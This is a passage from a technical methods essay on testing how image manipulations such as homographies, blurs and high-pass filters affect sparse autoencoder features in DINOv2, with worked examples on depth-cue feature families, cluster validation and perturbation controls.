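Borders can be a bigger problem. After the same homography, the picture fills only 58 per cent of its frame. If the software paints the rest black, the picture's left and right edges become two long, sharp lines that point towards (0, 500), which adds a strong perspective cue. Cropping to valid pixels avoids this. Here, a square 154 pixels wide fits inside the warped picture and holds exactly 11 by 11 of DINOv2's patches. The original needs a crop of the same size, although the two crops won't show quite the same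 part of the scene. Starting from a larger photograph is better, because the warped copy can then fill the model's usual frame. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, took a similar precaution when they predicted how a hand-designed description of edges changes under rotation and scaling. They predicted a block of 5 by 5 cells from a larger block of 9 by 9, so that the prediction could use content that moved in from outside the smaller block.

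The warp also changes the size and proportions of objects. Near the top edge, a window shrinks to 69 per cent of its width and 48 per cent of its height, which alone might weaken a feature that responds to large windows. An affine squeeze by the same two factors tests this, because it shrinks the window by the same amount but keeps parallel edges parallel.

Warping moves content to other tokens. The homography carries the point (100, 200) to about (71, 143), a shift of two patches horizontally and four vertically. Reading the activation at the original patch would therefore compare two different parts of the scene. The researcher should apply the coordinate map to the centre of the patch and read the token at the new position, perhaps along with its neighbours, because the content may now span several patches.

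Even when the activation is measured at the right token, the new position may affect it. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a patch's position from the output of a small DINOv2 model. They used microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom, and the probes still reached an R² of about 0.8 or more. The values of some output channels rose steadily across the image regardless of its content. Fel and colleagues also found three features that fire across the whole dataset and mark whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Translation is a good control because shifting the scene by 28 pixels across and 56 down moves it by the same two and four patches without interpolation, and each patch keeps its pixels. If the activation falls as much as it did under the warp, the change in position is a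 more likely explanation than the change in perspective.

### Invariance and equivariance

A response is invariant to a warp if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes in a predictable way that follows the warp, most simply by moving with the content. Lenc and Vedaldi write this as

φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x)

where x is an image, g is the transformation, φ gives the model's activations, and M is a map that must work for every image. Invariance is the special case in which M leaves the activations as they are. Suppose a railway feature has an activation of 4.0 on one patch and zero elsewhere, and a shift moves the 4.0 to the patch two columns to the right. The feature's sensitivity is 1 at the old patch and 0 at the new one. It is also 0 for the maximum over the picture, so the pooled activation is invariant even though the map of activations is equivariant.

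Lenc and Vedaldi estimated M for AlexNet, an early CNN. Turning photographs upside down raised its error on ImageNet from 43 to 75 per cent. A linear correction fitted to the first layer's activations brought the error back to 43 per cent, while a correction at the fifth layer brought it only to 51. Most of the information was therefore still present, in a rearranged form. In the fifth layer, more than 99 per cent of channels needed almost no correction for left-right flips, compared with 18 per cent for upside-down flips. This makes sense, as photographs often show mirror-image scenes but rarely upside-down ones.

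A network can also be equivariant through groups of features, as *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) explains. If one feature responds to horizontal edges and another to vertical ones, rotating the image 90 degrees swaps their activations. Each feature alone looks highly sensitive to rotation, but the pair still carries the same information.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, show how a feature can stop firing without the model losing information. They applied a filter that measures left-to-right changes in brightness to all 65,536 possible two-tone images of 4 by 4 pixels. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the outputs for each image and its rotated copy determine each other. The score was 1 after a half turn, because the outputs only change sign, and 0.195 after a quarter turn. An SAE feature's activation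 cannot be negative, so if a feature followed this filter, a half turn could silence it and activate a feature for the opposite direction. A perfect score is necessary for equivariance but doesn't prove it, because the outputs could determine each other without following a consistent rule.

Recent measurements suggest that transformers re-encode geometric changes more than they ignore them. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) applied small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, and compared each layer's activations before and after. Their equivariance score measures how well the two sets of activations match after a linear change of basis. Their invariance score also requires the spatial patterns to stay aligned. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, equivariance rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 in the middle layers and fell to 0.47 at the output, while invariance stayed between 0.03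 and 0.06. In ResNet-101, a CNN, equivariance fell from 0.94 to 0.51. A feature that moves with its object also lowers the invariance score, so pooled activations may change little even when the score is low. The equivariance score can also mislead, because Schlesinger and colleagues found that it drops for some networks designed to be equivariant if rotation also mixes their channels.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a DINOv2-based model of blood cells with rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Predicting that the activations would stay the same gave an R² of 0.777. A learned linear map raised this to 0.883, explaining nearly half of the remaining variation. They argue that an ordinary SAE may need a separate feature for the same pattern in each orientation, so a rotation could turn one feature off and another on.

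These studies used flips, rotations, shifts and scaling, none of which makes parallel lines converge. They also scored whole layers or sets of channels. A homography test of individual features would still have to check whether related features activate when the original feature stops responding.

### Why a small distortion can change a sparse code

Overlap between dictionary directions is another reason one feature can replace another. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, studied sparse coding, an older method related to the SAE that finds the activations for each image by optimisation instead of using a trained encoder. They learned a dictionary of 784 filters from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For very small perturbations, they measured the gain, which is the size of the change in the activations divided by the size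 of the change in the image. Elastic distortions that left the digit readable had a higher gain than changes towards a different image, and random noise had the lowest. In the hidden layer of a network trained to recognise the digits, the order of the first two was reversed.

The explanation starts with two active filters, d₁ and d₂, each of length 1, with an overlap (dot product) of c. Adding a small amount ε of d₁ to the image raises the first activation by ε and leaves the others alone, so the gain is 1. Adding ε(d₁ − d₂) instead raises the first activation by ε and lowers the second by ε, a total change of ε√2. The image changes by only ε√(2 − 2c), because the filters partly cancel. The gain is therefore

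√2 / √(2 − 2c) = 1/√(1 − c)

The gain is 1 with no overlap and 5 at c = 0.96. In the dictionary for digits, the difference between two overlapping filters often looked like a slight shift of the same pen stroke. Moving the stroke changes few pixels but transfers activation from one filter to the other.

Pairs of filters explain only part of the effect. For the first digit in the dataset, the largest overlap was about 0.6, which gives a gain of 1.6. Combinations of many filters can cancel more completely, and the largest gain for that digit was 6.33. A single pair would need an overlap of 0.975 to match it.

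It is unclear how far this applies to the features of a model such as DINOv2. The digits are 28 pixels wide, with no texture, lighting or perspective. The code also describes pixels directly, whereas an SAE describes activations that a deep network may already have made more stable. The gain also depends on the encoder. If an encoder only projects its input onto each direction, adding ε(d₁ − d₂) changes each of the two values by ε(1 − c). The gain is then √(1 − c), or 0.63 at an overlap of 0.6, so overlap makes the code less sensitive to such differences. Trained SAE encoders can learn something between these two extremes, so their gain has to be measured.

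A related switch occurs in SAEs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) moved a digit across an image and found that a standard SAE kept changing which features it used. It had only one activation per feature for the whole image, so it had no other way to represent position. Their alternative gives each feature a map of activations across the image, and it used largely the same features as the digit moved, with only their locations changing. An SAE applied to separate patch tokens can also reuse a feature at a new location, but a shift of less than a patch still changes what each token contains. So when a feature weakens under a warp, it is worth checking whether the features with the most similar directions become stronger.

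## Reading mixed profiles: the depth features of DINOv2

DINOv2 learned from photographs without any distance measurements, yet a linear map from its tokens estimates depth well. To find out which cues its features use, Fel and colleagues measured how five image manipulations affected the 100 features that mattered most for depth. They sorted the resulting sensitivity profiles into three families. Many features had mixed profiles, meaning that two or more manipulations affected them markedly. Mixed profiles are hard to interpret because several quite different features could produce the same one.

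### Selecting the depth features

Fel and colleagues first trained a depth head, a linear map from tokens to distances, on NYU Depth, a collection of indoor photographs with measured distances. The head divides the range of distances into 256 bins and gives each bin a score. If wⱼ is its weight vector for bin j, a token's score for that bin is

a · wⱼ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ · wⱼ)

Each feature contributes its activation zᵢ multiplied by dᵢ · wⱼ, the alignment of its direction with the bin. A feature's importance is its contribution at its average activation:

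φᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ] · (dᵢ · wⱼ)

The average includes tokens where the feature is inactive, so features that fire often tend to rank higher. A feature with a mean activation of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.3 has an importance of 0.15. A rarer feature with a mean activation of 0.02 and an alignment of 5 has an importance of 0.10, although it may largely determine the depth estimate in the few pictures where it fires. If the average was taken over indoor scenes, features for outdoor cues such as haze or a distant horizon would also rank low.

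The formula gives each feature 256 scores, one per bin, and Fel and colleagues do not explain how they combined these into one ranking. The scores are exact for the head's linear output, except for the part of each token that the SAE does not reconstruct. The final depth estimate also depends on how the head normalises the bins.

### The three families

The five manipulations were a local median blur to suppress shadows, a global blur to remove fine detail, a high-pass filter to emphasise geometry, a filter to retain contours, and a warp to distort perspective. Fel and colleagues drew the resulting profiles on a plane with UMAP, a method for mapping high-dimensional data, and found three clusters:

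| Family | Manipulations with a marked effect | Cues named by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | Warping, high-pass filter | Perspective lines, converging structures |
| Shadow-based | Mainly the median filter | Soft lighting gradients, cast shadows |
| Local frequency transitions | Blur, median filter | Changes between detailed and smooth regions |

The contour filter does not define any of the families, and it is unclear which operation it performs. The version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, calls it edge-preserving smoothing in the main text but soft edge enhancement in the appendix. These operations could have opposite effects on a feature that responds to gravel.

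The number of mixed profiles is also uncertain. "Some" features mix cues according to the main text, and "many" do according to the appendix. In a post about the study, Fel and colleagues write that "most" do, while a subset responds strongly to one type of cue. The three families may therefore describe most of the 100 features or only the clearest cases.

The written description omits much of what a reader would need to repeat the test, including the filter settings and the number of photographs. It does not explain how activations were pooled over tokens, whether a rise in activation counts as sensitivity, or how strongly a manipulation must affect a feature to place it in a family. It also mentions no matched controls or measure of uncertainty. The Kempner Institute's *DinoVision* (2025), an interactive viewer for the 32,000 features, shows where each feature fires and which features fire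 together. Its documentation lists the contents of its data file, such as map coordinates and firing counts, but it lists no perturbation results or code for producing them.

### Whether the profiles fit the labels

Fel and colleagues named the families after looking at both the profiles and the images that went with each cluster. Since such images can suggest the wrong cue, it is worth asking what the profiles alone would support:

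| Family | Profile expected if the label is right | Reported profile |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | Falls under a warp that changes the convergence; little change, or a rise, under a high-pass filter | Sensitive to warping and the high-pass filter |
| Shadow-based | Falls under a high-pass filter if the feature needs soft gradients; falls under a median filter only if the shadows are narrow | Sensitive mainly to the median filter |
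| Local frequency transitions | Falls under blur and the median filter | Sensitive to blur and the median filter |

The shadow label has the weakest support. A median filter preserves steady gradients and wide shadows, while a high-pass filter removes soft lighting. A feature that depends on soft lighting should therefore react mainly to the high-pass filter, but sensitivity to the high-pass filter is instead characteristic of the projective family. A feature that weakens under a median filter but not much under a blur could just as easily depend on thin lines or corners. The label would be more plausible if the median window was very large, or if "local" means that the filter covered only the shaded parts of each picture.

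For the projective family, a rise in activation under a high-pass filter would support the label, since converging edges survive the filter. The rise might occur because the filter removes shading that was competing with the lines. A fall would suggest that the feature also depends on something the filter removes, such as the difference in brightness between a wall and a floor. The sensitivity to warping is better evidence, but how to interpret it depends on whether the warp moved the point of convergence or bent the lines.

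The third label fits its profile, but a simpler one would too, because a feature for plain gravel would also weaken under blur and a median filter without responding to any transition. Fel and colleagues compare this family with high-low frequency detectors, which Schubert and colleagues described in the journal *Distill* in 2021. These detectors respond to a boundary with fine detail on one side and little on the other, such as the edge of a sharply focused animal against an out-of-focus background.

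Blurring the left half of a photograph that contains only gravel would distinguish a gravel feature from a transition feature. The gravel feature fires everywhere on the original and stops firing in the blurred half. The transition feature should not fire on the original, but should fire along the new boundary and stop when the blur covers the whole picture. Some transition features may need the detail on a particular side, so each half should be blurred in turn. Raw activations are the better measure here, because the relative change s is not useful for a feature that starts at or near zero.

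### Checking the clusters

UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space, then places the points on a plane, pulling neighbours together and pushing other points apart. It rescales distances according to how crowded each region is, so gaps on the map don't reliably reflect gaps in the data. Fel and colleagues note, about another of their maps, that UMAP preserves only local geometry. Its settings can also change how separate the groups look. With 100 features, for example, a common default of 15 neighbours links each point to about 15 per cent of the others.

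Each profile here has only five numbers, so a researcher can plot all ten pairs of manipulations directly and check whether the gaps are real. Clustering should also use these five numbers instead of the map's coordinates.

A clustering algorithm will find groups even in data that has none. Suppose the features differ only in their sensitivity to blur, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Dividing this range into thirds gives three groups. The variance within each third is one ninth of the total, so the groups explain 89 per cent of the variance, even though the boundaries are arbitrary.

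A null comparison guards against this. One first scores how well separated the real clusters are, for example with the silhouette, which for a single feature is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from the feature to the others in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the silhouette is 0.6. The next step is to run the same clustering on many artificial sets of 100 profiles, drawn from a single continuous cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real data. If the real profiles have an average silhouette of 0.55 and almost none of the artificial sets exceed 0.40, that is good evidence for separate groups. If the artificial sets often reach 0.55, the families may be regions of one continuum.

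The simpler null shuffles each manipulation's sensitivities among the features, but this destroys the correlations between manipulations. If some features are generally fragile and others robust, the real profiles will look more organised than the shuffled ones even if the features don't form families. A null drawn from a single Gaussian keeps the correlations, but it may fit poorly if many sensitivities are close to 0 or 1.

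Resampling tests whether the clusters depend on particular photographs. The researcher draws a new set of photographs from the original ones, with repeats allowed, recalculates all the profiles and clusters them again. Two features that share a cluster in 97 of 100 rounds probably belong together, while the grouping is uncertain for a pair that does so in 55. A cluster of 30 features might also contain only a few distinct patterns if many of the features are near-duplicates. Fel and colleagues found that the top 100 directions for each task were more similar to one another than randomly chosen directions were. Keeping one feature from each set of near-duplicates would show whether the cluster still forms.

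Some evidence of grouping doesn't depend on the filters. Fel and colleagues plotted the directions of the 500 most important depth features on their two main axes of variation and saw two groups, whereas 500 random features showed no visible structure. They suggest that this may reflect the cue families. The plot supports the idea that depth features are organised in some way, but two groups are not an obvious match for three families, and it does not show whether features with similar directions also have similar profiles. A useful control would be to apply the five manipulations to features that fire as often as the depth features but matter little for depth. If the same three clusters appeared, they would reflect how features in general react to these filters rather than how DINOv2 represents depth.

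### Four causes of a mixed profile

Even a well-defined cluster can contain features that react to several manipulations for different reasons. For example, a hypothetical feature might have a sensitivity of 0.45 to blur and 0.50 to a high-pass filter. The obvious explanation is that it combines two cues, fine detail and broad lighting. If so, it should respond to each cue when the other stays fixed. Researchers can test this with computer-generated scenes by rendering the same floor with or without a fine pattern and under even or uneven light.

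Alternatively, both filters may weaken the same cue. With σ = 2, for example, both pass half the contrast of stripes 10.7 pixels apart. A feature that responds only to such stripes, in proportion to their contrast, would have a sensitivity of 0.5 to each filter. This is close to the invented profile, yet the feature uses neither fine detail nor broad lighting. Weakening only a narrow band of frequencies around one cycle per 10.7 pixels would test this explanation. The activation of the stripe feature should fall sharply, while that of a feature combining very fine detail with very broad lighting should barely change.

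A mixed average can also hide two kinds of photograph. The feature might respond to detail in pictures of gravel and to lighting in pictures of rooms:

| | Sensitivity to blur | Sensitivity to high-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel photographs (half the set) | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Room photographs (half the set) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.50 |

No photograph in this set has the average profile. If each photograph were plotted as a point, this feature would form two groups at opposite corners, whereas a feature that combines the cues in every picture would form one group near the middle. Noise can blur this distinction, so it helps to identify the groups at one filter strength and check them at another. In an evenly lit picture, even a feature that always uses both cues will seem to use only detail, because there is little lighting variation to remove. The evidence for two separate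 responses is therefore strongest when the photographs contain both cues and the feature still reacts to only one of them.

The last possibility is that the feature is fragile in general, so almost any alteration would weaken it by about half. A simple test is to add random noise with the same energy as each filter's change. If the noise also gives a sensitivity of about 0.45, the original profile is poor evidence that the feature depends on either cue. Activations just above the SAE's threshold are especially likely to be fragile in this way.

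Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Collapse*, tested whether networks trained to estimate depth ignore edges that make no physical sense, using several controls of this kind. They took the 15 largest connected edges from each photograph, rotated them by up to 60 degrees, moved them by up to a quarter of the picture's width and height, and drew them as dark marks covering about 36 per cent of the picture. They then measured how much the predicted depth map differed from the prediction for the clean photograph.

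The main control was high-pass noise, scaled for each picture to the same average squared change in pixel values as the marks. Other controls put noise only where the moved edges would lie, or altered the original edges without moving them. The table shows each effect relative to that of the main control, over 1,449 indoor photographs. Both versions of Depth Anything build on DINOv2:

| Alteration | MiDaS v2.1 | MiDaS DPT | Depth Anything v1 | Depth Anything V2 |
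|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass noise over the whole picture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise in the area of the moved edges | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Noise on the original edges | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 1.71 |
| Edges in the wrong position | 1.22 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 3.15 |

For Depth Anything V2, misplaced edges did 3.15 times as much damage as the noise, so sensitivity to high-frequency energy cannot explain the whole result. But noise on the original edges did 1.71 times as much damage. About a third of the excess (0.71 of 2.15) therefore appeared when no edges had moved, and only the rest is good evidence that position matters. With only the main control, the whole excess would have seemed to come from the false positions.

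These ratios are less suitable for ranking the networks. A network that hardly reacts to noise has a small denominator, so its ratio can be high even if its reaction to misplaced edges is ordinary. Dividing each sensitivity of DINOv2's features by their sensitivity to a control would create the same problem. Reporting the two sensitivities separately avoids it.

The damage also spread beyond the marked area. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the prediction inside that area with the clean one, they recovered only 47 per cent of the change, so a control that examined only the altered patches would have missed much of the effect.

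### Pairing two manipulations

Applying two manipulations separately and then together shows whether their effects add up. If s_A and s_B are a feature's sensitivities to each one and s_AB is its sensitivity to both, the interaction is

I = s_AB − (s_A + s_B)

Suppose one manipulation removes all the detail in a picture, another removes all the uneven lighting, and neither affects anything else. Three features that all start with an activation of 4.0 could react very differently:

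| Feature | Without detail | Without lighting | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two cues | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs both cues | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Needs at least one | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | +1 |

The last feature uses both cues, but its ordinary profile contains only zeros. Tests that apply one manipulation at a time would miss its dependence on the cues, and in the DINOv2 study it would look like a feature that none of the filters affect.

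A negative interaction is harder to interpret. A feature that needs both cues gives −1, but so does a feature that uses only one cue, if both manipulations destroy that cue. Rendered pictures that show one cue at a time can distinguish these cases, since the single-cue feature should still fire when its cue appears alone.

Negative values also arise because sensitivity cannot exceed 1. If the separate sensitivities are 0.7 and 0.8, the interaction is at most −0.5, however the feature works. Weaker manipulations make differences easier to detect because they keep sensitivities further below this limit. Effects that multiply also produce a negative interaction. Two filters that each halve the activation together leave a quarter of it, so the interaction is 0.75 − (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.25. The order of the filters can also matter, because a blur followed by a median filter produces a different picture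 from the reverse, so a careful test includes both orders.

Work on vision-language models, which answer in words when asked about a picture, shows why pairs of cues are useful. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark with nine controlled depth cues, including shadow, texture gradient, perspective and focus.

Focus alone seldom shows which of two objects is closer, so the benchmark mostly pairs it with another cue. Perspective can't be varied entirely by itself, because raising the camera changes both the perspective of the ground and the height of objects in the picture. The experimenters therefore changed the texture of the ground to add or remove perspective lines. Adding them improved the models' depth judgements for most combinations of cues. The two exceptions paired height in the picture with focus or with colour saturation.

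It also matters whether a manipulation produced the intended change. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) rendered pairs of objects whose size and vertical position either agreed or conflicted with their true depth. Because an object's shape and the projection can alter how large it looks, the study measured size and position in the rendered image and adjusted each scene until both had the intended relation to depth. It also selected photographs with similar conflicts, but could not control the other properties of those scenes.

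### Unmixing a profile

If a researcher knows how much of each cue the manipulations remove, simple algebra can estimate how much a feature depends on each cue. Consider again the invented feature with sensitivities of 0.45 and 0.50:

| Manipulation | Share of detail removed | Share of lighting removed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| High-pass filter | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

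Let d be the feature's weight for detail and l its weight for lighting, where a weight is the share of the activation that would disappear if the cue were removed completely. Then

0.8d + 0.1l = 0.45
0.1d + 0.9l = 0.50

The solution is d = 0.5 and l = 0.5. Small errors change these estimates only slightly. For example, if the sensitivity to blur were 0.50 instead of 0.45, the estimates would be about 0.56 for detail and 0.49 for lighting.

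Now replace the high-pass filter with a median filter that removes 0.7 of the detail and 0.2 of the lighting. The same feature has a sensitivity of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45 to this filter, so the equations become

0.8d + 0.1l = 0.45
0.7d + 0.2l = 0.45

The solution is still 0.5 for each weight, but it is now fragile:

| Measured sensitivity to blur | Detail weight | Lighting weight |
|---|---|---|
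| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

The two filters in the second pair remove nearly the same things, so the estimate of the lighting weight depends on a small difference between their effects. An error of 0.05 in one reading shifts that weight by about 0.39, enough to make a balanced feature look like a "lighting feature" or a "detail feature". Solving for the weights means dividing by the determinant of the removal shares, which is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.71 for the first pair and 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.09 for the second.

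Fitting the weights to all three filters by least squares keeps this problem small. An error of 0.05 in the blur reading then shifts the detail weight by about 0.04 and the lighting weight by about 0.01. Adding a median filter to the set therefore does no harm, but the filter is a poor substitute for a manipulation that mainly changes the lighting.

The same difficulty applies to the DINOv2 families, since the shadow and frequency families differ mainly in their sensitivity to blur. Burgert and colleagues found that the Gaussian blur and median filter they tested removed almost equal amounts of texture. If Fel and colleagues used similar settings, a modest error could put a feature in the wrong family.

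All of this assumes linearity, meaning that the total drop is the sum of each cue's weight multiplied by the share removed. The assumption fails if the feature requires both cues, if either cue is enough on its own, or if the feature is unaffected by the loss of detail until most of it has gone. A milder blur can test this. If it removes 0.4 of the detail and 0.05 of the lighting, the invented feature's sensitivity should be 0.225. A reading close to zero would suggest a threshold, and the weights would then have no clear meaning.

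Under the model, paired manipulations can also interact even when the feature is perfectly linear. If each filter removes its usual share of what remains, a blur followed by the high-pass filter would leave 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the detail and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the lighting. The predicted sensitivity is then 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.865. The separate sensitivities add up to 0.95, so the predicted interaction is −0.085. The measured interaction should be compared with this value instead of zero.

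If any perturbation tends to lower a feature's activation, every estimated weight can be too high. Suppose matched noise, which removes neither cue, lowers the activation by 0.20. Subtracting this from both readings leaves 0.25 and 0.30, and the estimated weights fall from 0.5 each to 0.27 for detail and 0.30 for lighting. The two original readings alone would not have shown that the weights were too high.

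The hardest part is measuring how much of each cue a filter removes. For photographs, the result depends on the measure chosen for each cue, and "detail" may cover several things that a feature treats differently. Rendered scenes are easier, because an experimenter can produce the same room with and without a shadow and measure how much of the difference remains after each filter.

### Depth cues in other networks

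Researchers looked for depth cues inside networks before SAEs made it practical to test single features. In *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019) searched for the smallest set of pixels from which a depth network could reproduce its own prediction. They trained a second network to produce a mask for each picture, penalising changes in the predicted depth and the number of pixels kept.

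At the setting used for indoor scenes, the mask kept about 36 per cent of the pixels. The depth error rose by 37 per cent, from 0.555 to 0.758, so the discarded pixels still mattered. Edge strength did not determine which edges the masks kept. For example, they included the faint line where a bed met the floor but left out a much stronger edge at the bottom of a cabinet. They also covered the interiors of small objects. Using an ordinary edge map as the mask gave less accurate depth. In road scenes, the masks consistently highlighted the area around the vanishing point.

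This suggests that the networks used perspective, but the area around a vanishing point also contains the most distant road, cars and buildings. Like a RISE map, a mask shows which pixels are useful but not which property makes them useful. Hu and colleagues found similar masks on indoor scenes for all four networks they studied, so the pattern is at least not specific to one design.

Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, asked instead whether a model's internal vectors contain the information needed to use particular cues. They built six tasks and trained a small non-linear network, or probe, to solve each one from the frozen vectors of 20 models. Only three of the six cues have a counterpart among the DINOv2 families:

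| Cue | Task for the probe | Related DINOv2 family |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Find the horizon line | None |
| Light and shadow | Decide whether a shadow belongs to an object | Shadow-based |
| Occlusion | Decide whether an object is partly hidden | None |
| Perspective | Find the main vanishing point | Projective geometry |
| Size | Decide which of two objects is larger in 3D | None |
| Texture gradient | Decide which part of a textured surface is closer | Local frequency transitions, in part |

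The gaps may reflect the choice of manipulations. None of the five was designed to change an object's height in the picture, what it hides or its familiar size, so features for these cues could not easily form a separate family. They might instead have mixed profiles or show no strong effects.

DINOv2 ranked among the top five models overall, and Danier and colleagues conclude that its features help with every cue they tested except texture gradient. On that task, all three models trained on several views of the same scene finished in the top four, ahead of DINOv2. Danier and colleagues suggest that training on different views of a surface teaches a model about the surface's fine detail. The texture task was also the only one with synthetic images. Each showed a flat, textured surface at an angle, and random flips kept the probe from relying on height in the image.

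This result seems to conflict with the post by Fel and colleagues, which calls their third family "texture-gradient cues". The paper's name for it, "local frequency transitions", fits better. A texture gradient is gradual, as when paving stones look smaller and closer together with distance, whereas a transition is abrupt, as when sharp fur meets a blurred background. DINOv2 could have many features for abrupt transitions and still represent gradual changes poorly. To test a feature, one could render a paved surface at several slants while keeping the average size of the stones constant. A texture-gradient feature should change its response with the slant, while a transition feature should barely respond at all, because the surface contains no abrupt change.

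A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about a cue, but this information may be spread over hundreds of features, and no single feature has to depend on the cue. A perturbation test can show that one feature depends on a cue, but not that the model has enough information to solve a task with it. When the two methods agree, as they do on perspective, the evidence is therefore more convincing than either result alone.

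Danier and colleagues also found that models that scored better on the cues tended to estimate depth better. To see whether the cues themselves help, they trained DINOv2 further on the six tasks. With the new vectors alone, depth accuracy on NYU Depth fell from 87.78 to 87.06 per cent. Joining the new vectors to the original ones raised it to 88.46 per cent, while joining random noise to the originals did not help. The gain is small, and some of the pictures for the size task also came from NYU Depth. On a separate set of photographs, the rate of disagreement with human depth judgements fell only from 11.99 to 11.72 per cent.

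Later studies have tested more cues, using a dedicated manipulation for each. *Cue3D* (2025), for example, separately tests shading, texture, silhouette, occlusion, perspective, edges and local continuity in seven methods that build a 3D object from one picture. Shading was especially important, and the methods may have relied too heavily on silhouettes. The DINOv2 experiment lacks a dedicated shading manipulation, which would test the shadow family more directly than a median filter. However, *Cue3D* measures the quality of the finished 3D object, so its results cannot be applied to single features.

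*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail to perceive the slant of a surface from its texture. This is consistent with the weak texture-gradient results for models trained on single views, but the failure could also arise in the language model, after the image encoder has represented the slant correctly. Testing the encoder's features on the same surfaces would help locate the failure.

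## Where perturbation evidence misleads

Perturbation evidence can mislead in several ways, which need different checks. A filter may leave part of a cue in place, or two filters may remove the same cue. Even with a perfect filter, the model may react to the strangeness of the altered image, or it may have learned during training to tolerate the alteration. The SAE may also represent the altered image poorly, or a second cue may keep the feature active after the first is removed.

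### Unnatural images

A feature's activation can fall because a filtered picture is unlike anything the model saw in training. A high-pass filtered photograph of a railway shows thin lines on an almost uniform grey. If a railway feature drops from 4.0 to 1.0 on this picture, the feature may depend on the missing shading, or the earlier layers may work poorly on unusual images.

Removing the pixels that a method ranks as most important to a classifier lowers accuracy, but the unfamiliar blank areas could cause some of the loss. To address this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, filled the gaps with a constant colour and trained a new network from scratch. If the new network does worse than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed,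 the ranking has found pixels with information that the rest of the image doesn't provide. Retraining makes a large difference. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network still reached about 64 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77 per cent on intact images.

This remove-and-retrain test measures how much information the remaining pixels contain, not what the original network used. Suppose a railway feature depends entirely on the sleepers. A network trained on pictures without sleepers would probably learn to recognise railways by their rails and lose little accuracy, even though removing the sleepers would stop the original feature from firing. The original feature may not even exist in the new network. SAEs add to the difficulty because their features vary between training runs even when the model stays the same. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive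 Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the same language model from different random starting points. In five of their models, only 47 to 63 per cent of the features had a close match in another run.

Rendered scenes require no retraining. A researcher can render the same track with and without sleepers while keeping the rails, light and camera the same. Both pictures look equally artificial, so comparing them should cancel out much of the effect of their artificiality. The feature must first fire about as strongly on the rendered track as it does on photographs; otherwise the test provides little evidence about its normal behaviour.

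Edited photographs stay closer to the training data. An image generator could paint gravel over the sleepers of a railway track and leave the rest of the scene alone, but it may add traces that people cannot see. In *Probing Perturbation Invariance in DINOv2*, Labaz and Rumezhak found that DINOv2's representations of AI-generated images changed more under noise than its representations of real photographs did. A good control is to pass the photograph through the same generator without requesting a change, then compare the edited picture with this copy instead of the original.

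A rise in the number of active features gives some warning of distribution shift. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), whose SAEs were trained only on natural images, reported that cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them activated many more features. With squares 28 pixels wide, the average number of active features rose by 38 at layer 6, the largest increase of any layer. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a small language model trained on stories without spelling mistakes, where a typo in every word activated nearly 30 per cent more features.

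The count of active features may rise even when the model is working normally, because a shuffled picture has more seams and abrupt changes than the original and so may really contain more patterns. The count is uninformative for an SAE that always keeps a fixed number of features, so Suresh and colleagues left such SAEs out. The DINOv2 dictionary applies a threshold after training, so its count can rise.

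### Blur in the training data

DINOv2's self-supervised training includes blurred pictures and rewards the model for representing altered copies of a picture similarly. A feature for gravel may therefore keep firing on slightly blurred gravel because the model has learned to recognise gravel even when it is blurred. A researcher who saw that blurring had little effect might wrongly conclude that the feature responds to broad shading.

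Labaz and Rumezhak's study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, bears on this indirectly. They altered real photographs and the output of five image generators, and measured how far DINOv2's patch tokens moved, using cosine distance. They then expressed the gap between real and generated images as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The table gives the gap for the generator whose images were hardest to tell from photographs:

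| Perturbation | Relation to DINOv2's training, according to Labaz and Rumezhak | Gap between real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, radius 1 pixel | Within the training range | 0.134 |
| Blur, radius 2 pixels or more | Beyond the training range | At least 1.47 |
| Noise, σ = 100 | Absent from training | 0.93 |

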